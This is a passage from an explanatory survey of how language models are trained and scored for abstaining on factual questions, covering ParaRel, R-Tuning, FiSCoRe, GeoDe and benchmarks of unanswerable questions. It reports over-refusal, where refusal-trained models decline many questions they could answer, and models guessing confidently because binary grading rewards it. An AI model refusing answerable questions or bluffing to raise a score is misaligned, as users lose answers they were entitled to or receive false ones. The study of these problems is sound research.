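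In An and Xu's extreme case, the test has no known questions. They report that F1rel gives 1 to the model that refuses everything and 0.67 to the one that guesses half the time, but these are the values of F1abs. Because N₁ is zero, the formula for F1rel gives zero for the model that guesses and zero divided by zero for the one that refuses everything. F1rel works only when a test contains both known and unknown questions.

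### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examine the general tests that developers use to compare models. They argue that pretraining leaves a model prone to giving plausible false answers, often called hallucinations, and that the usual grading then discourages it from withholding them.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains errors from pretraining by comparing producing statements with judging them. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold. The paper proves that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. The classifier can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling. It can't learn birthdays this way because they follow no pattern, and each person has one right date and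 364 wrong ones.

For such arbitrary facts, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. ParaRel's facts fit this analysis only loosely, because names and common objects often give clues to the answer.

The bound assumes a model whose probabilities match its training text reasonably well, as pretraining encourages. It does not make false answers inevitable, because a program that correctly answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise responds "I don't know" would never give one. Later training could in principle move a model toward such behavior, but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages it.

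A binary grader gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. As with LAMA's precision at 1, a wrong guess loses no points, so abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing.

Kalai and colleagues then checked how ten popular benchmarks score abstentions. Nine give them no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response that contains a false claim. They doubt that more tests devoted to hallucination will help much, because a model that does well on such a test by abstaining would lose points on nearly all the others.

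### Penalties for wrong answers

Their remedy is a penalty that makes a guess worth taking only above a stated level of confidence, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score for answering is above zero. Multiplying that score by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so answering is better only if p is greater than t.

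A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5, 3 points when t = 0.75, and 9 points when t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which does not match its formula.) When t = 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The next table applies these penalties to three models on 1,000 questions, including the selective model from the worked example.

| Threshold | Answers all: 500 right, 500 wrong | Selective: 400 right, 120 wrong | Refuses all |
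|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| t = 0.5 | 0 | 280 | 0 |
| t = 0.75 | −1,000 | 40 | 0 |
| t = 0.9 | −4,000 | −680 | 0 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, the model that always answers scores highest. At t = 0.5 and t = 0.75, the selective model scores highest. At t = 0.9, the selective model would have scored higher by refusing every question, because only 77% of its answers are right. The total score is positive exactly when accuracy on the answered questions is above t, so once someone has chosen t, the rule combines accuracy and answer rate in a single number.

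Kalai and colleagues note that several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have used penalties of this kind. They propose adding the penalties to established benchmarks instead of creating new ones, and stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, which earlier research on hallucination had mostly not done. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others, so the result depends on which penalty the tester chooses. If the threshold is stated, a model can adjust to it, and one model may score best at every threshold. The team calls this adjustment behavioral calibration, and testers can check it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate at different thresholds.

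R-Tuning asks a model whether it is sure but does not specify how sure it has to be. FiSCoRe uses a threshold in its training reward but does not mention that threshold in its instructions to the model. Neither method lets a user ask for more caution on a medical question than on a pub quiz. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, two tests of current models, score refusals differently from wrong answers.

### How strong is the case against right-or-wrong grading?

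The point about expected scores is arithmetic, and Kalai and colleagues call its proof trivial. It does not by itself establish why models guess. Their evidence for that explanation is a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment that trains the same model under different scoring rules. Developers need not optimize their models for every benchmark on which they publish scores. In its article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI wrote that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but that most of them encourage guessing. In the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) likewise present accuracy scores as a reason why hallucinations persist after pretraining creates them.

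Right-or-wrong grading is also useful because it measures what a model can produce when it has to answer. A tester needs to know this before deciding which refusals were unnecessary. The conflict with honesty largely disappears if the model states both its best answer and its doubt, as the main version of R-Tuning allows. If a model says "Bulgaria, but I am unsure," one grader can give full marks for the answer and another can score the doubt.

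Kalai and colleagues argue that even a model that can search needs refusals and penalties, because search sometimes fails to find a clear answer, and right-or-wrong grading then still rewards a guess.

They acknowledge that their scheme is crude. It has only three outcomes, so it penalizes a birth date wrong by a day as much as one wrong by a century. It also counts a long biography with one false sentence as an error, just like one that is entirely made up. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does in practice, but that harm varies too much between uses and users. These are good reasons not to treat any one threshold as correct, though they apply even more strongly to grading with only two outcomes.

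### Recognizing right answers and refusals

All these scores depend on the tester being able to tell right answers, wrong answers and refusals apart. For ParaRel, testers usually do this by string matching. Zhang and colleagues look for the recorded answer in the first few tokens of the response. An and Xu use bidirectional matching, which also accepts a response contained in the recorded answer, so "Maid" counts as right when the recorded answer is "Minute Maid".

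Looser matching corrects some unfair misses but creates new errors. A program that compares only letters will find "Niger" in "Nigeria", and one that accepts a match if either string contains the other will accept "Guinea" for "Equatorial Guinea", a different country. It still won't match "Holland" with "Netherlands". For training, An and Xu grouped answers by meaning, using a language model to check whether two answers imply each other. They used string matching for the test, so the same answer could be right in training and wrong in the evaluation.

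A matching error can also put a question in the wrong row of the confusion matrix. Suppose the initial model answers "USA" and the program marks it wrong because the recorded object is "United States of America". The question is then classed as unknown. The trained model will appear to have learned a fact if it gives the full name, or to have failed to abstain if it answers "USA" again.

Refusals are harder to match because they have no fixed wording. The 16 refusals that R-Tuning-R uses in training include "There is much debate" and "It is difficult to predict", neither of which contains the word "know". Wen and colleagues list five broad types of abstention: admitting a lack of knowledge, stating an inability to help, rejecting the question's premise, giving several views without choosing one, and answering cautiously with a warning. Only an admission of ignorance or doubt fits ParaRel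 questions, which have right answers and are neither controversial nor dangerous.

Some responses contain both a refusal and an answer. Wen and colleagues call it partial abstention when a model writes that it cannot answer but then suggests a possible answer. If that suggestion matches the recorded object, a program that looks for the object first would count the response as right, while one that looks for refusal phrases first would count it as an abstention. Researchers who report an answer rate therefore need to state which check comes first.

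A fixed format, such as R-Tuning's "sure" or "unsure", avoids much of this. FiSCoRe has the model put its answer and its confidence between separate tags. The tags make responses longer (from about 3 tokens to about 16 for Llama 3 on ParaRel), and ordinary chatbots do not use them.

For free text, the main alternatives are human graders and a second language model that acts as a judge. A model judge can accept "Holland" for "Netherlands" and recognize a refusal even if its wording isn't on any list. But it may also lack the fact being tested, and Kalai and colleagues warn that judges occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct. Such mistakes increase the reward for guessing, because even a wrong guess may earn a point. ParaRel's short recorded answers limit this risk because the judge only has to compare two names, whereas several benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey require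 it to assess a mathematical answer or a long response.

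## How well do models trained to refuse do on ParaRel?

On ParaRel's in-domain test, R-Tuning barely changed how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary instruction tuning on three models from 2023. The scores below are average precision, in percent.

| Model | In-domain, ordinary tuning | In-domain, R-Tuning | Out-of-domain, ordinary tuning | Out-of-domain, R-Tuning |
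|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 92.89 | 93.23 | 68.42 | 69.41 |
| LLaMA-7B | 93.32 | 93.64 | 78.08 | 74.61 |
| LLaMA-13B | 94.00 | 94.44 | 64.12 | 77.30 |

In-domain, R-Tuning gained less than half a point. Ranking the ordinary models' answers only by the probability the model gave each one already produced an average precision of 93% or 94%.

In out-of-domain tests, R-Tuning raised the score by 13 points for LLaMA-13B and 1 point for OpenLLaMA-3B, but lowered it by 3.5 points for LLaMA-7B. Much of LLaMA-13B's gain comes from its low score with ordinary tuning, which was 14 points below LLaMA-7B's even though the two models were about equally accurate (42% and 43%). Zhang and colleagues suggested that ordinary tuning leaves a model's confidence poorly calibrated. An unlucky training run could also explain the low score, since they reported a single score for each model with no margin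 of error.

In a second experiment, the team trained the models on a mixture of ParaRel and four other datasets. R-Tuning's lead on ParaRel was again greatest for the largest model, LLaMA-13B, at 5.0 points. It was 0.2 points for the smallest model, and LLaMA-7B again did slightly worse than with ordinary tuning. LLaMA-13B benefited in both experiments, so its gain is probably not luck, but the size of the gain is uncertain. On HaluEval, a dataset that none of the models had trained on, R-Tuning led by 1 to 5 points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. But HaluEval supplies a passage with each question, so it does not test recall.

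Another of their tests bears on what "sure" measures. They used the "sure" probabilities from R-Tuning-U, the version that labels questions by how much a model's answers vary, to rank the answers of an ordinarily tuned model. For LLaMA-13B, average precision was 79.7% in-domain and 50.5% out of domain. Ranking the same answers by how often they recurred in ten runs gave 89.4% and 69.1%, and a random ranking would have given about 66% and 41%. Both models came from the same base, so if "sure" mainly reflected how hard a question is, it should have worked well for either. The confidence may instead be specific to the model's own answer. Or most of R-Tuning-U's ranking ability may come from the probability of the answer, which counts toward its own score but was not used in this test.

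### What refusal costs

The downside of refusal is easier to see with R-Tuning-R, the version that refuses outright. The table gives the share of all questions that each model got right and wrong, next to the shares for ordinarily tuned models, which answer every question.

| Test and model | R-Tuning-R: right | R-Tuning-R: wrong | Ordinary: right | Ordinary: wrong | Break-even cost of an error |
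|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, 3B | 37% | 8% | 61% | 39% | 0.74 |
| In-domain, 7B | 38% | 6% | 64% | 36% | 0.86 |
| In-domain, 13B | 38% | 6% | 67% | 33% | 1.02 |
| Out-of-domain, 3B | 18% | 23% | 39% | 61% | 0.54 |
| Out-of-domain, 7B | 20% | 9% | 43% | 57% | 0.50 |
| Out-of-domain, 13B | 23% | 7% | 42% | 58% | 0.37 |

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and an error −c. The break-even cost is the value of c at which the two models score the same. For LLaMA-13B out of domain,

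c = (41.8 − 23.0) ÷ (58.2 − 7.2) = 0.37

If a right answer earns one point, refusing therefore gives the better total on unfamiliar relations once each error loses a little over a third of a point, and on familiar relations once each error loses about one point. Under the penalty rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, these penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of about 0.27 and 0.50.

This comparison is unfair to the ordinary model, which could also decline questions if a developer set a threshold on the probability of its answers. On in-domain questions, the ordinary LLaMA-13B has an accuracy of 66.5% and an average precision of 94.0%. If precision falls steadily as less confident answers are included, at least 86% of the model's most confident 44% of answers must be right. R-Tuning-R answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right, so training the model to refuse achieved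 little in-domain that a threshold could not have. The ordinary model's out-of-domain average precision is too low to support the same conclusion for out-of-domain questions.

The best method also depends on how often the user wants an answer. Zhang and colleagues tried training the model on either the recorded answer or a refusal, whichever gave the smaller loss. LLaMA-13B trained this way got 34% of all out-of-domain questions right and 22% wrong. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses between 0.23 and 0.72 points, this method scores highest of the three. Ordinary tuning scores highest when the penalty is smaller, and R-Tuning-R when it is larger. The researchers concluded that no tuning method can achieve both high accuracy and a high answer rate, because the model's knowledge is limited.

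A developer can adjust how often a model refuses without retraining it. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to begin each response with a marker that classifies it as an answer or a refusal. The model refuses when the probability of the refusal marker reaches a threshold, which the developer can change at any time. Jain and colleagues did not test the method on ParaRel.

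### Which questions the models refused

Zhang and colleagues also ran each base model on only the questions that its R-Tuning-R version had answered. Those scores let us calculate what share of the refused questions were "known", meaning that the base model had answered them correctly, and what share were "unknown".

| Test and model | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused |
|---|---|---|
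| In-domain, 3B | 12% | 80% |
| In-domain, 7B | 16% | 80% |
| In-domain, 13B | 17% | 84% |
| Out-of-domain, 3B | 37% | 69% |
| Out-of-domain, 7B | 49% | 84% |
| Out-of-domain, 13B | 40% | 86% |

The models clearly learned to tell known questions from unknown ones, even for relations they had not trained on. The two larger models refused unknown questions about as reliably out of domain as in domain. But all three models refused far more known questions out of domain, where LLaMA-7B refused nearly half of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

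The smallest model did badly in another way, because training made it slightly less accurate on the out-of-domain questions it chose to answer. It got 44.0% of them right, while its base model got 46.7% of the same questions right.

### Why ordinary tuning raised accuracy so much

Refusing meant losing many correct answers in-domain, because ordinary tuning worked well there. It raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy from 41.5% to 66.5% on facts that were not among the training questions. The model might have learned how to phrase an answer, become better at recalling facts it already held, or learned which answers are common for each relation.

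Format probably accounts for much of the gain, since the scoring can miss a base model's right answer if it comes too late in the output. Training examples also show how specific an answer should be, such as whether to give a birthplace as a city or a country. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary*, solved examples in the prompt raised LLaMA2's accuracy on ParaRel by 24 points without training, close to the 25 points that tuning added to LLaMA-13B. The models and test questions differed, but little of the gain from prompting is likely to come from learning common answers, since a handful of examples can't reveal many of them.

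Guessing common answers must have helped somewhat. ParaRel's majority baseline is far too weak to explain an accuracy of 66.5%, but such guesses raise accuracy if they are right on even some of the questions the model would otherwise miss. Tuning added only 7.3 points out of domain, where the relations were new, so the other 18 or so points of the in-domain gain seem to require training on the same relations. Those points could come from learning which answers are frequent or what form the answer takes for each relation.

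Gekhman and colleagues' experiment on EntityQuestions supports the recall explanation. Their prompts already showed the base model the expected format, and tuning hardly helped with questions the model had missed on every attempt. Most of the new correct answers on that dataset were therefore to questions the model could already answer under some conditions, though ParaRel's answers may be easier to guess.

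Zhang and colleagues did not separate these explanations. A simple check would be to count how many of the newly correct answers were the most common object for their relation in the training data. The explanations are hard to separate in one of their examples, where a tuned model correctly gave French as Joseph Conombo's native language, but French is also the most common answer for that relation in LAMA.

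On in-domain questions, LLaMA-13B with ordinary tuning got 66.5% right, while R-Tuning-R answered only 44.0%. R-Tuning-R therefore refused some questions that the ordinary model got right, and these made up at least 22.5% of all questions and 40% of its refusals. If the ordinary model recalled those answers, R-Tuning-R taught its model to withhold knowledge, but if the ordinary model guessed them, refusing was more honest, even though it lowered the score.

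### Grouping answers by meaning

R-Tuning-U measures how much a model's answers vary but compares them as strings of characters. If a model answers "Netherlands" five times and "Holland" five times, the entropy is 0.69 and the model appears uncertain, although all ten answers agree. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, avoided this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring the spread. A second model checks whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, and if they do, they go into the same group. With M answers in groups C₁, C₂ and so on,

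semantic entropy = −Σᵢ (|Cᵢ|/M) ln(|Cᵢ|/M)

In the example, there is one group of ten, so the semantic entropy is 0.

The model answers each training question once with very little randomness and ten more times with high randomness. If the semantic entropy of the ten answers exceeds a threshold, the training target is "I don't know the answer". Otherwise, it is the model's own first answer. Unlike R-Tuning-U, this method doesn't use the recorded answers to its training questions. It also avoids training the model to state facts it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues found that such training can damage what a model already knows. However, if the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, that answer becomes a training target.

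Tjandra and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, Natural Questions and two other datasets. They reported that it produced up to 30.1% less hallucination than R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U for sentence-length answers and up to 8.7% less for short ones. The gain should be smaller for short answers, such as ParaRel's, because there are fewer ways to word them.

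They also proposed a score that measures how far a model is from answering everything correctly:

distance = √[(wrong² + (1 − right)²) ÷ 2]

where "wrong" and "right" are shares of all questions and lower is better. Applied to LLaMA-13B, it agrees with the break-even analysis at a cost of about one half. Out of domain, R-Tuning-R scores 0.55 and ordinary tuning 0.58. In-domain, ordinary tuning is ahead, with 0.33 against 0.44.

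### FiSCoRe

Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so all ten answers to a question are treated alike. With FiSCoRe, An and Xu judge each answer separately. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned more. One round of training works like this:

1. The model answers a question ten times, each time adding "sure" or "unsure".
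2. A smaller language model groups the answers by meaning.
3. A response earns the confidence reward if it is "sure" and its group has at least five answers, or if it is "unsure" and its group has fewer than five.
4. A response earns a separate reward if its answer matches the recorded one, and another for using the required format.
5. The training compares each response's total reward with the average for the ten and makes the better ones more probable.

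The weights are 1 for confidence, 2 for format and 4 for a right answer. Suppose the model answers "Bulgaria" six times, "Romania" twice, and "Serbia" and "Greece" once each, always in the correct format. If Bulgaria is right, the rewards are as follows:

| Response | Confidence | Format | Right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, sure | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Bulgaria, unsure | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
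| Romania, unsure | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Romania, sure | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If Romania were the right answer, "Bulgaria, sure" would earn 3 points and "Bulgaria, unsure" only 2. The confidence reward would encourage the model to be sure of a wrong answer because it had given that answer often. The larger reward for a right answer counteracts this by making the model more likely to answer "Romania".

When An and Xu removed that reward in a test on TriviaQA, the model marked almost every answer "unsure". It could still earn the confidence reward by giving ten different wrong answers and marking them all "unsure".

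Judging each answer separately helps when a model gives both right and wrong answers to the same question. When asked which mythical beings lived on the slopes of Mount Etna, Llama 3 usually gave the right answer, "Cyclops", but sometimes gave a wrong one, such as "Centaurs". After reinforcement learning with a reward based on semantic entropy, the model marked its wrong answers "sure" too. With FiSCoRe, it marked three wrong answers "unsure" and kept the right ones.

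### Results on ParaRel and transfer to other datasets

An and Xu trained Llama 3 on ParaRel with each method, then tested it on ParaRel and on three datasets not used in training: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ (science exam questions). In the table, "prompt only" means the model had no extra training and was told to add "sure" or "unsure", with six examples. R-Tuning here means the version that refuses outright. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answered correctly without abstaining. The other columns give F1rel, which balances answering known questions against declining unknown ones.

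| Method, Llama 3 8B | ParaRel accuracy | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 41.9 | 69.3 | 55.0 | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| R-Tuning | 40.5 | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| R-Tuning-U | 40.5 | 75.2 | 47.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| Semantic-entropy tuning | 45.9 | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with semantic entropy | 35.1 | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
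| FiSCoRe | 59.4 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning has the highest F1rel on ParaRel, but FiSCoRe gives 19 more right answers per 100 questions. FiSCoRe's F1rel is lower because it is worse at declining unknown questions, with an F1abs of 67.1 against R-Tuning's 79.6. Part of that gap may come from how the score treats questions that a model learned to answer during training. An and Xu give no rule for these. A user who wants right answers might well prefer FiSCoRe even on ParaRel.

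FiSCoRe does clearly better than R-Tuning on the other datasets. Llama 3 answered 68.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly before training, 26.3% after R-Tuning on ParaRel, and 61.7% after FiSCoRe. On SciQ, R-Tuning reduced accuracy from 65.3% to 14.6%. On TriviaQA, a prompt alone gave a better F1rel than R-Tuning on ParaRel.

These results qualify the claim that refusal is a general skill. R-Tuning's models refused questions from other datasets, but they also refused many they could have answered, as Zhang and colleagues' models had done on new ParaRel relations. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites a similar finding by Feng and colleagues, that abstention learned through instruction tuning transfers poorly to new domains and models.

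An and Xu credit the better transfer to both reinforcement learning and their separate rewards. The table fits this account, though the size of each contribution varies by dataset. On TriviaQA, F1rel rises by 17.3 points when reinforcement learning replaces ordinary training that uses semantic entropy, and FiSCoRe adds another 5.8. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning adds 9.5 points and FiSCoRe another 11.8. But the models trained with reinforcement learning also always write an answer before judging it, whereas the others answer or refuse directly. Judging a written answer may be easier than predicting whether one will be right, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of reinforcement learning.

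A second model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, shows the same pattern of transfer. On TriviaQA, FiSCoRe scored 81.1 and R-Tuning scored 54.4. But on ParaRel, the prompt alone scored 80.2, above FiSCoRe's 76.6 and only 2.5 points below R-Tuning's 82.7. Qwen could already judge many of its ParaRel answers without abstention training, so a study that omits a prompted baseline can overstate what training adds.

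The training data also differ from those in the original R-Tuning study. An and Xu used 15,000 ParaRel samples, whereas Zhang and colleagues' in-domain training set has 5,575 questions. The extra samples must come from other relations or additional wordings. If they include other wordings of facts in the test, the ParaRel scores are too high, though this would not explain the results on the other datasets. An and Xu also removed questions with a semantic entropy below 1 because these made the model abstain too rarely. This cutoff excludes any question where at least seven of the ten answers agree.

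FiSCoRe also takes three to four times as long as plain prompting to generate a response, because the model writes out an answer even when it abstains. On datasets not used in its training, it gave more wrong answers than semantic-entropy tuning because it refused less often.

### GeoDe and the choice of training data

R-Tuning may transfer badly because some of its training labels are wrong. GeoDe, by An and colleagues, tries to remove the doubtful ones. It uses a probe, the kind of simple classifier that *Inside-Out* used to look for hidden knowledge, and trains it on 10,000 questions that the model has already answered. From the model's hidden vector x for a question, the probe estimates whether the model will answer correctly. Its decision boundary is the set of points where it considers a right and a wrong answer equally likely, and the distance from that boundary is

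d = |w · x + b| ÷ ‖w‖

where w and b are the weights that the probe has learned. GeoDe then measures this distance for the remaining training questions and keeps only the 25% farthest from the boundary. Questions on the "known" side keep their recorded answers, and questions on the other side get "I don't know". The model trains on these examples in the ordinary way.

The distance does identify doubtful labels. For the tenth of questions nearest the boundary, the probe did little better than chance, and its accuracy rose steadily with distance. When An and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the farthest quarter, it reached an F1rel of 77.6 on TriviaQA, compared with 74.6 for a quarter from the middle and 73.2 for the nearest quarter. Keeping too few questions also lowered the score, to 68.1 with only the farthest 6.25%.

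A simpler filter achieved part of GeoDe's gain over R-Tuning on TriviaQA. R-Tuning scored 75.0, and the variant that keeps only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers scored 76.2. GeoDe scored 1.4 points higher than that variant.

The team trained GeoDe on TriviaQA and tested it on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SciQ and SimpleQA, but not on ParaRel. The results help explain the poor transfer from ParaRel because the team also tested R-Tuning trained on TriviaQA with the same Llama 3 model. The table gives F1rel.

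| Method and training data, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, trained on ParaRel | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| FiSCoRe, trained on ParaRel | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| R-Tuning, trained on TriviaQA | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 |
| GeoDe, trained on TriviaQA | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 |

Training on TriviaQA instead of ParaRel raised R-Tuning's score on TriviaQA, as expected, but it also greatly improved the scores on Natural Questions and SciQ, which were new to the model in both cases. The method can therefore transfer reasonably well, and ParaRel's narrow range of questions may explain much of the poor transfer from ParaRel. ParaRel has only 31 relations and repeats the same few sentence forms, whereas TriviaQA's quiz questions vary widely in subject and wording. A model trained on ParaRel may learn to answer questions that look familiar and refuse the rest.

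The comparison is not controlled, because the two studies used different amounts of training data and describe different ways of grading answers. FiSCoRe describes string matching, and GeoDe describes using a language model as judge. Yet the prompted baseline's scores are identical in both studies, to the decimal, on all three datasets. An and colleagues may have reused the earlier figures, in which case their comparison with that baseline mixes two grading methods. A difference in grading probably does not explain the gaps of 15 to 25 points in R-Tuning's scores, but it could matter for the smaller differences in the table.

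The balance of training examples also matters. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share paired with answers instead of refusals. As that share rose, the model gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. They concluded that this kind of training can't eliminate over-refusal and hallucination at the same time.

### ParaRel in larger training mixtures

Some researchers now use ParaRel as one of several training sets. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) introduces HonestyBench, which combines ten question-answering datasets to train models to recognize what they know and to test how well they do it. Its training set has 560,000 samples from ParaRel, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and two datasets whose questions require combining several facts. This variety could make models less likely to learn one dataset's style, and HonestyBench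 includes separate datasets, such as PopQA, to test whether the training transfers.

HonestyBench's ParaRel test is less reliable. The researchers randomly chose 3,000 ParaRel questions for testing and used the other 134,199 for training. Together, these are more than five times as many questions as in Zhang and colleagues' version, which has one per fact, so HonestyBench must include several wordings of many facts. Unless the researchers kept all the wordings of a fact together, the training set almost certainly contains other wordings of most of the facts tested. A model could then answer correctly because it learned the fact during this training, and its ParaRel score would not measure how well it recognizes the limits of what it knew before.

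## Does refusal extend to questions that have no answer at all?

Training on ParaRel can teach a model to decline questions whose answers it lacks. The question of when Andorra joined the European Union is different because Andorra never joined, so every model should decline or correct it. If both cases require the same ability, a model trained on ParaRel should also decline or correct questions that have no answer.

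### When the right list is empty

A relation-based probe can include questions that have no answer if it asks for a list. In the LM-KBC challenge, which has run at the International Semantic Web Conference since 2022, a system receives a subject and a relation and must list every matching object. Sometimes the correct list is empty, because Iceland, for example, has no land borders and a living person has no place of death.

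The organizers score each list with precision, recall and F1, as KAMEL does, and add two rules for empty lists. An empty prediction gets a precision of 1, and any prediction gets a recall of 1 when the correct list is empty. A system that lists no neighbors for Iceland therefore has an F1 of 1. If it names Norway, its precision and F1 fall to 0. Listing no neighbors for France also gives an F1 of 0, because recall is 0.

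But a system may return an empty list because it has learned that Iceland is an island or because it has no information about Iceland, and it gets full marks in either case. Wikidata can record "no value" separately from "unknown value", but a list of objects cannot express that difference. LM-KBC can therefore show that a system correctly returned nothing, but not why.

### SelfAware, FalseQA, NEC and KUQ

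Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on questions without answers from three datasets:

- SelfAware contains 1,032 questions with no definite answer and 2,337 ordinary ones. One question without an answer is "Often called high energy particles, what gives life to them?"
- FalseQA contributes 2,365 questions that contradict common sense, such as "List the reason why mice can catch cats?"
- NEC contributes 2,078 questions about invented concepts, such as the typical lifespan of a wild "Leogoteo", an animal that does not exist.

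A fourth dataset, KUQ (Known Unknown Questions), contains questions whose answers nobody knows, such as those about unsolved problems and future events. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a KUQ question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. A small Llama model answered yes, and the researchers counted this as a failure to abstain. Many readers would consider a cautious yes reasonable, so it is less clear which questions count as unanswerable in KUQ than in NEC.

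A model could refuse these questions for different reasons. Mice and cats are familiar animals, so a model has to detect that the claim about them is false. For the Leogoteo question, it only has to detect that the name is unfamiliar, which is also a good reason to decline a ParaRel question about an obscure person. The SelfAware question is so muddled that a model might refuse because it cannot identify what "them" refers to.

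### R-Tuning's refusal rates

The table gives the percentage of questions each model refused. Zhang and colleagues told the base models and the models with ordinary tuning that they could refuse.

| Dataset | Model | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-R | Ordinary tuning | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 3B | 90.99 | 99.22 | 5.23 | 18.90 |
| SelfAware | 7B | 95.45 | 98.55 | 34.79 | 16.96 |
| SelfAware | 13B | 96.61 | 99.71 | 12.21 | 28.00 |
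| FalseQA | 3B | 87.32 | 98.31 | 2.07 | 9.98 |
| FalseQA | 7B | 96.62 | 97.67 | 18.35 | 8.92 |
| FalseQA | 13B | 95.90 | 99.07 | 6.00 | 24.10 |
| NEC | 3B | 95.72 | 99.90 | 0.96 | 7.31 |
| NEC | 7B | 99.18 | 99.52 | 20.55 | 2.02 |
| NEC | 13B | 98.17 | 99.90 | 2.36 | 4.76 |

R-Tuning clearly changed how the models responded. Ordinary tuning made the 3B and 13B models refuse less often than before, which fits the theory that training only on answers teaches a model to guess. But it made the 7B model refuse more often on all three datasets, which the theory doesn't explain.

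Zhang and colleagues do not specify which training data they used for the models in these tests, so the results cannot establish that training on ParaRel alone teaches a model to refuse questions that have no answer. They trained some models on ParaRel alone, some on the exam questions in MMLU, and some on a mixture of five datasets. The mixture includes FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which "not enough info" is one of the possible answers, so a model trained on the mixture would already have practiced recognizing that evidence is missing.

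### Why a refusal rate is not enough

All the questions in these tests lacked answers, so a program that always refuses would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that models trained with R-Tuning can refuse questions that contradict common sense or lie outside their knowledge. That conclusion needs evidence that the same models still answer ordinary questions.

After R-Tuning-R on half of the MMLU subjects, their 3B model answered only 2.4% of the questions from the other half, although every question had an answer. If a model refuses almost everything, a 98% refusal rate on FalseQA doesn't show that it recognizes unanswerable questions. The 13B model gives somewhat better evidence. After R-Tuning-R on ParaRel, it refused about 70% of questions from new relations, which had answers, while the 13B model in the table refused at least 99% on each dataset. If these were the same model,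 it refused unanswerable questions more often, but it also refused most of the answerable ones.

SelfAware's answerable questions would have made a better test possible. Suppose the 13B R-Tuning model had also faced those 2,337 questions, and count a refusal as correct only if the question has no answer. Its refusal rate of 96.61% on the other 1,032 is compatible with very different F1 scores for refusing:

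| Share of answerable questions refused | F1 for refusing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 93% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 48% |

A program that refuses everything would have an F1 score of 47%. The reported figure could therefore come from an excellent model or from one barely better than this program.

Even this test would mix the two senses of "unanswerable" (the model doesn't know the answer, or no answer exists). If the model refuses an ordinary question because it lacks the fact, SelfAware counts the refusal as an error, but the scoring used for ParaRel counts it as a success. To measure both abilities, a tester has to report refusals separately for questions whose answers the model knows, questions whose answers it doesn't know, and questions with no answer.

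### AbstentionBench

Later tests also include questions that a model should answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They examined 82 existing datasets and chose those in which at least some questions call for abstention, including FalseQA and KUQ. They also made new versions of three science and mathematics tests by deleting the information before the final question.

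They grouped the questions into six kinds, which overlap somewhat:

| Kind | Why a model should abstain | What could make an answer possible |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | There is no agreed answer | A new discovery or the passage of time |
| False premise | The question assumes something false | A corrected question |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Newer information |
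| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | A stated point of view |
| Underspecified context | The situation lacks a necessary detail | The missing detail |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | A clearer question |

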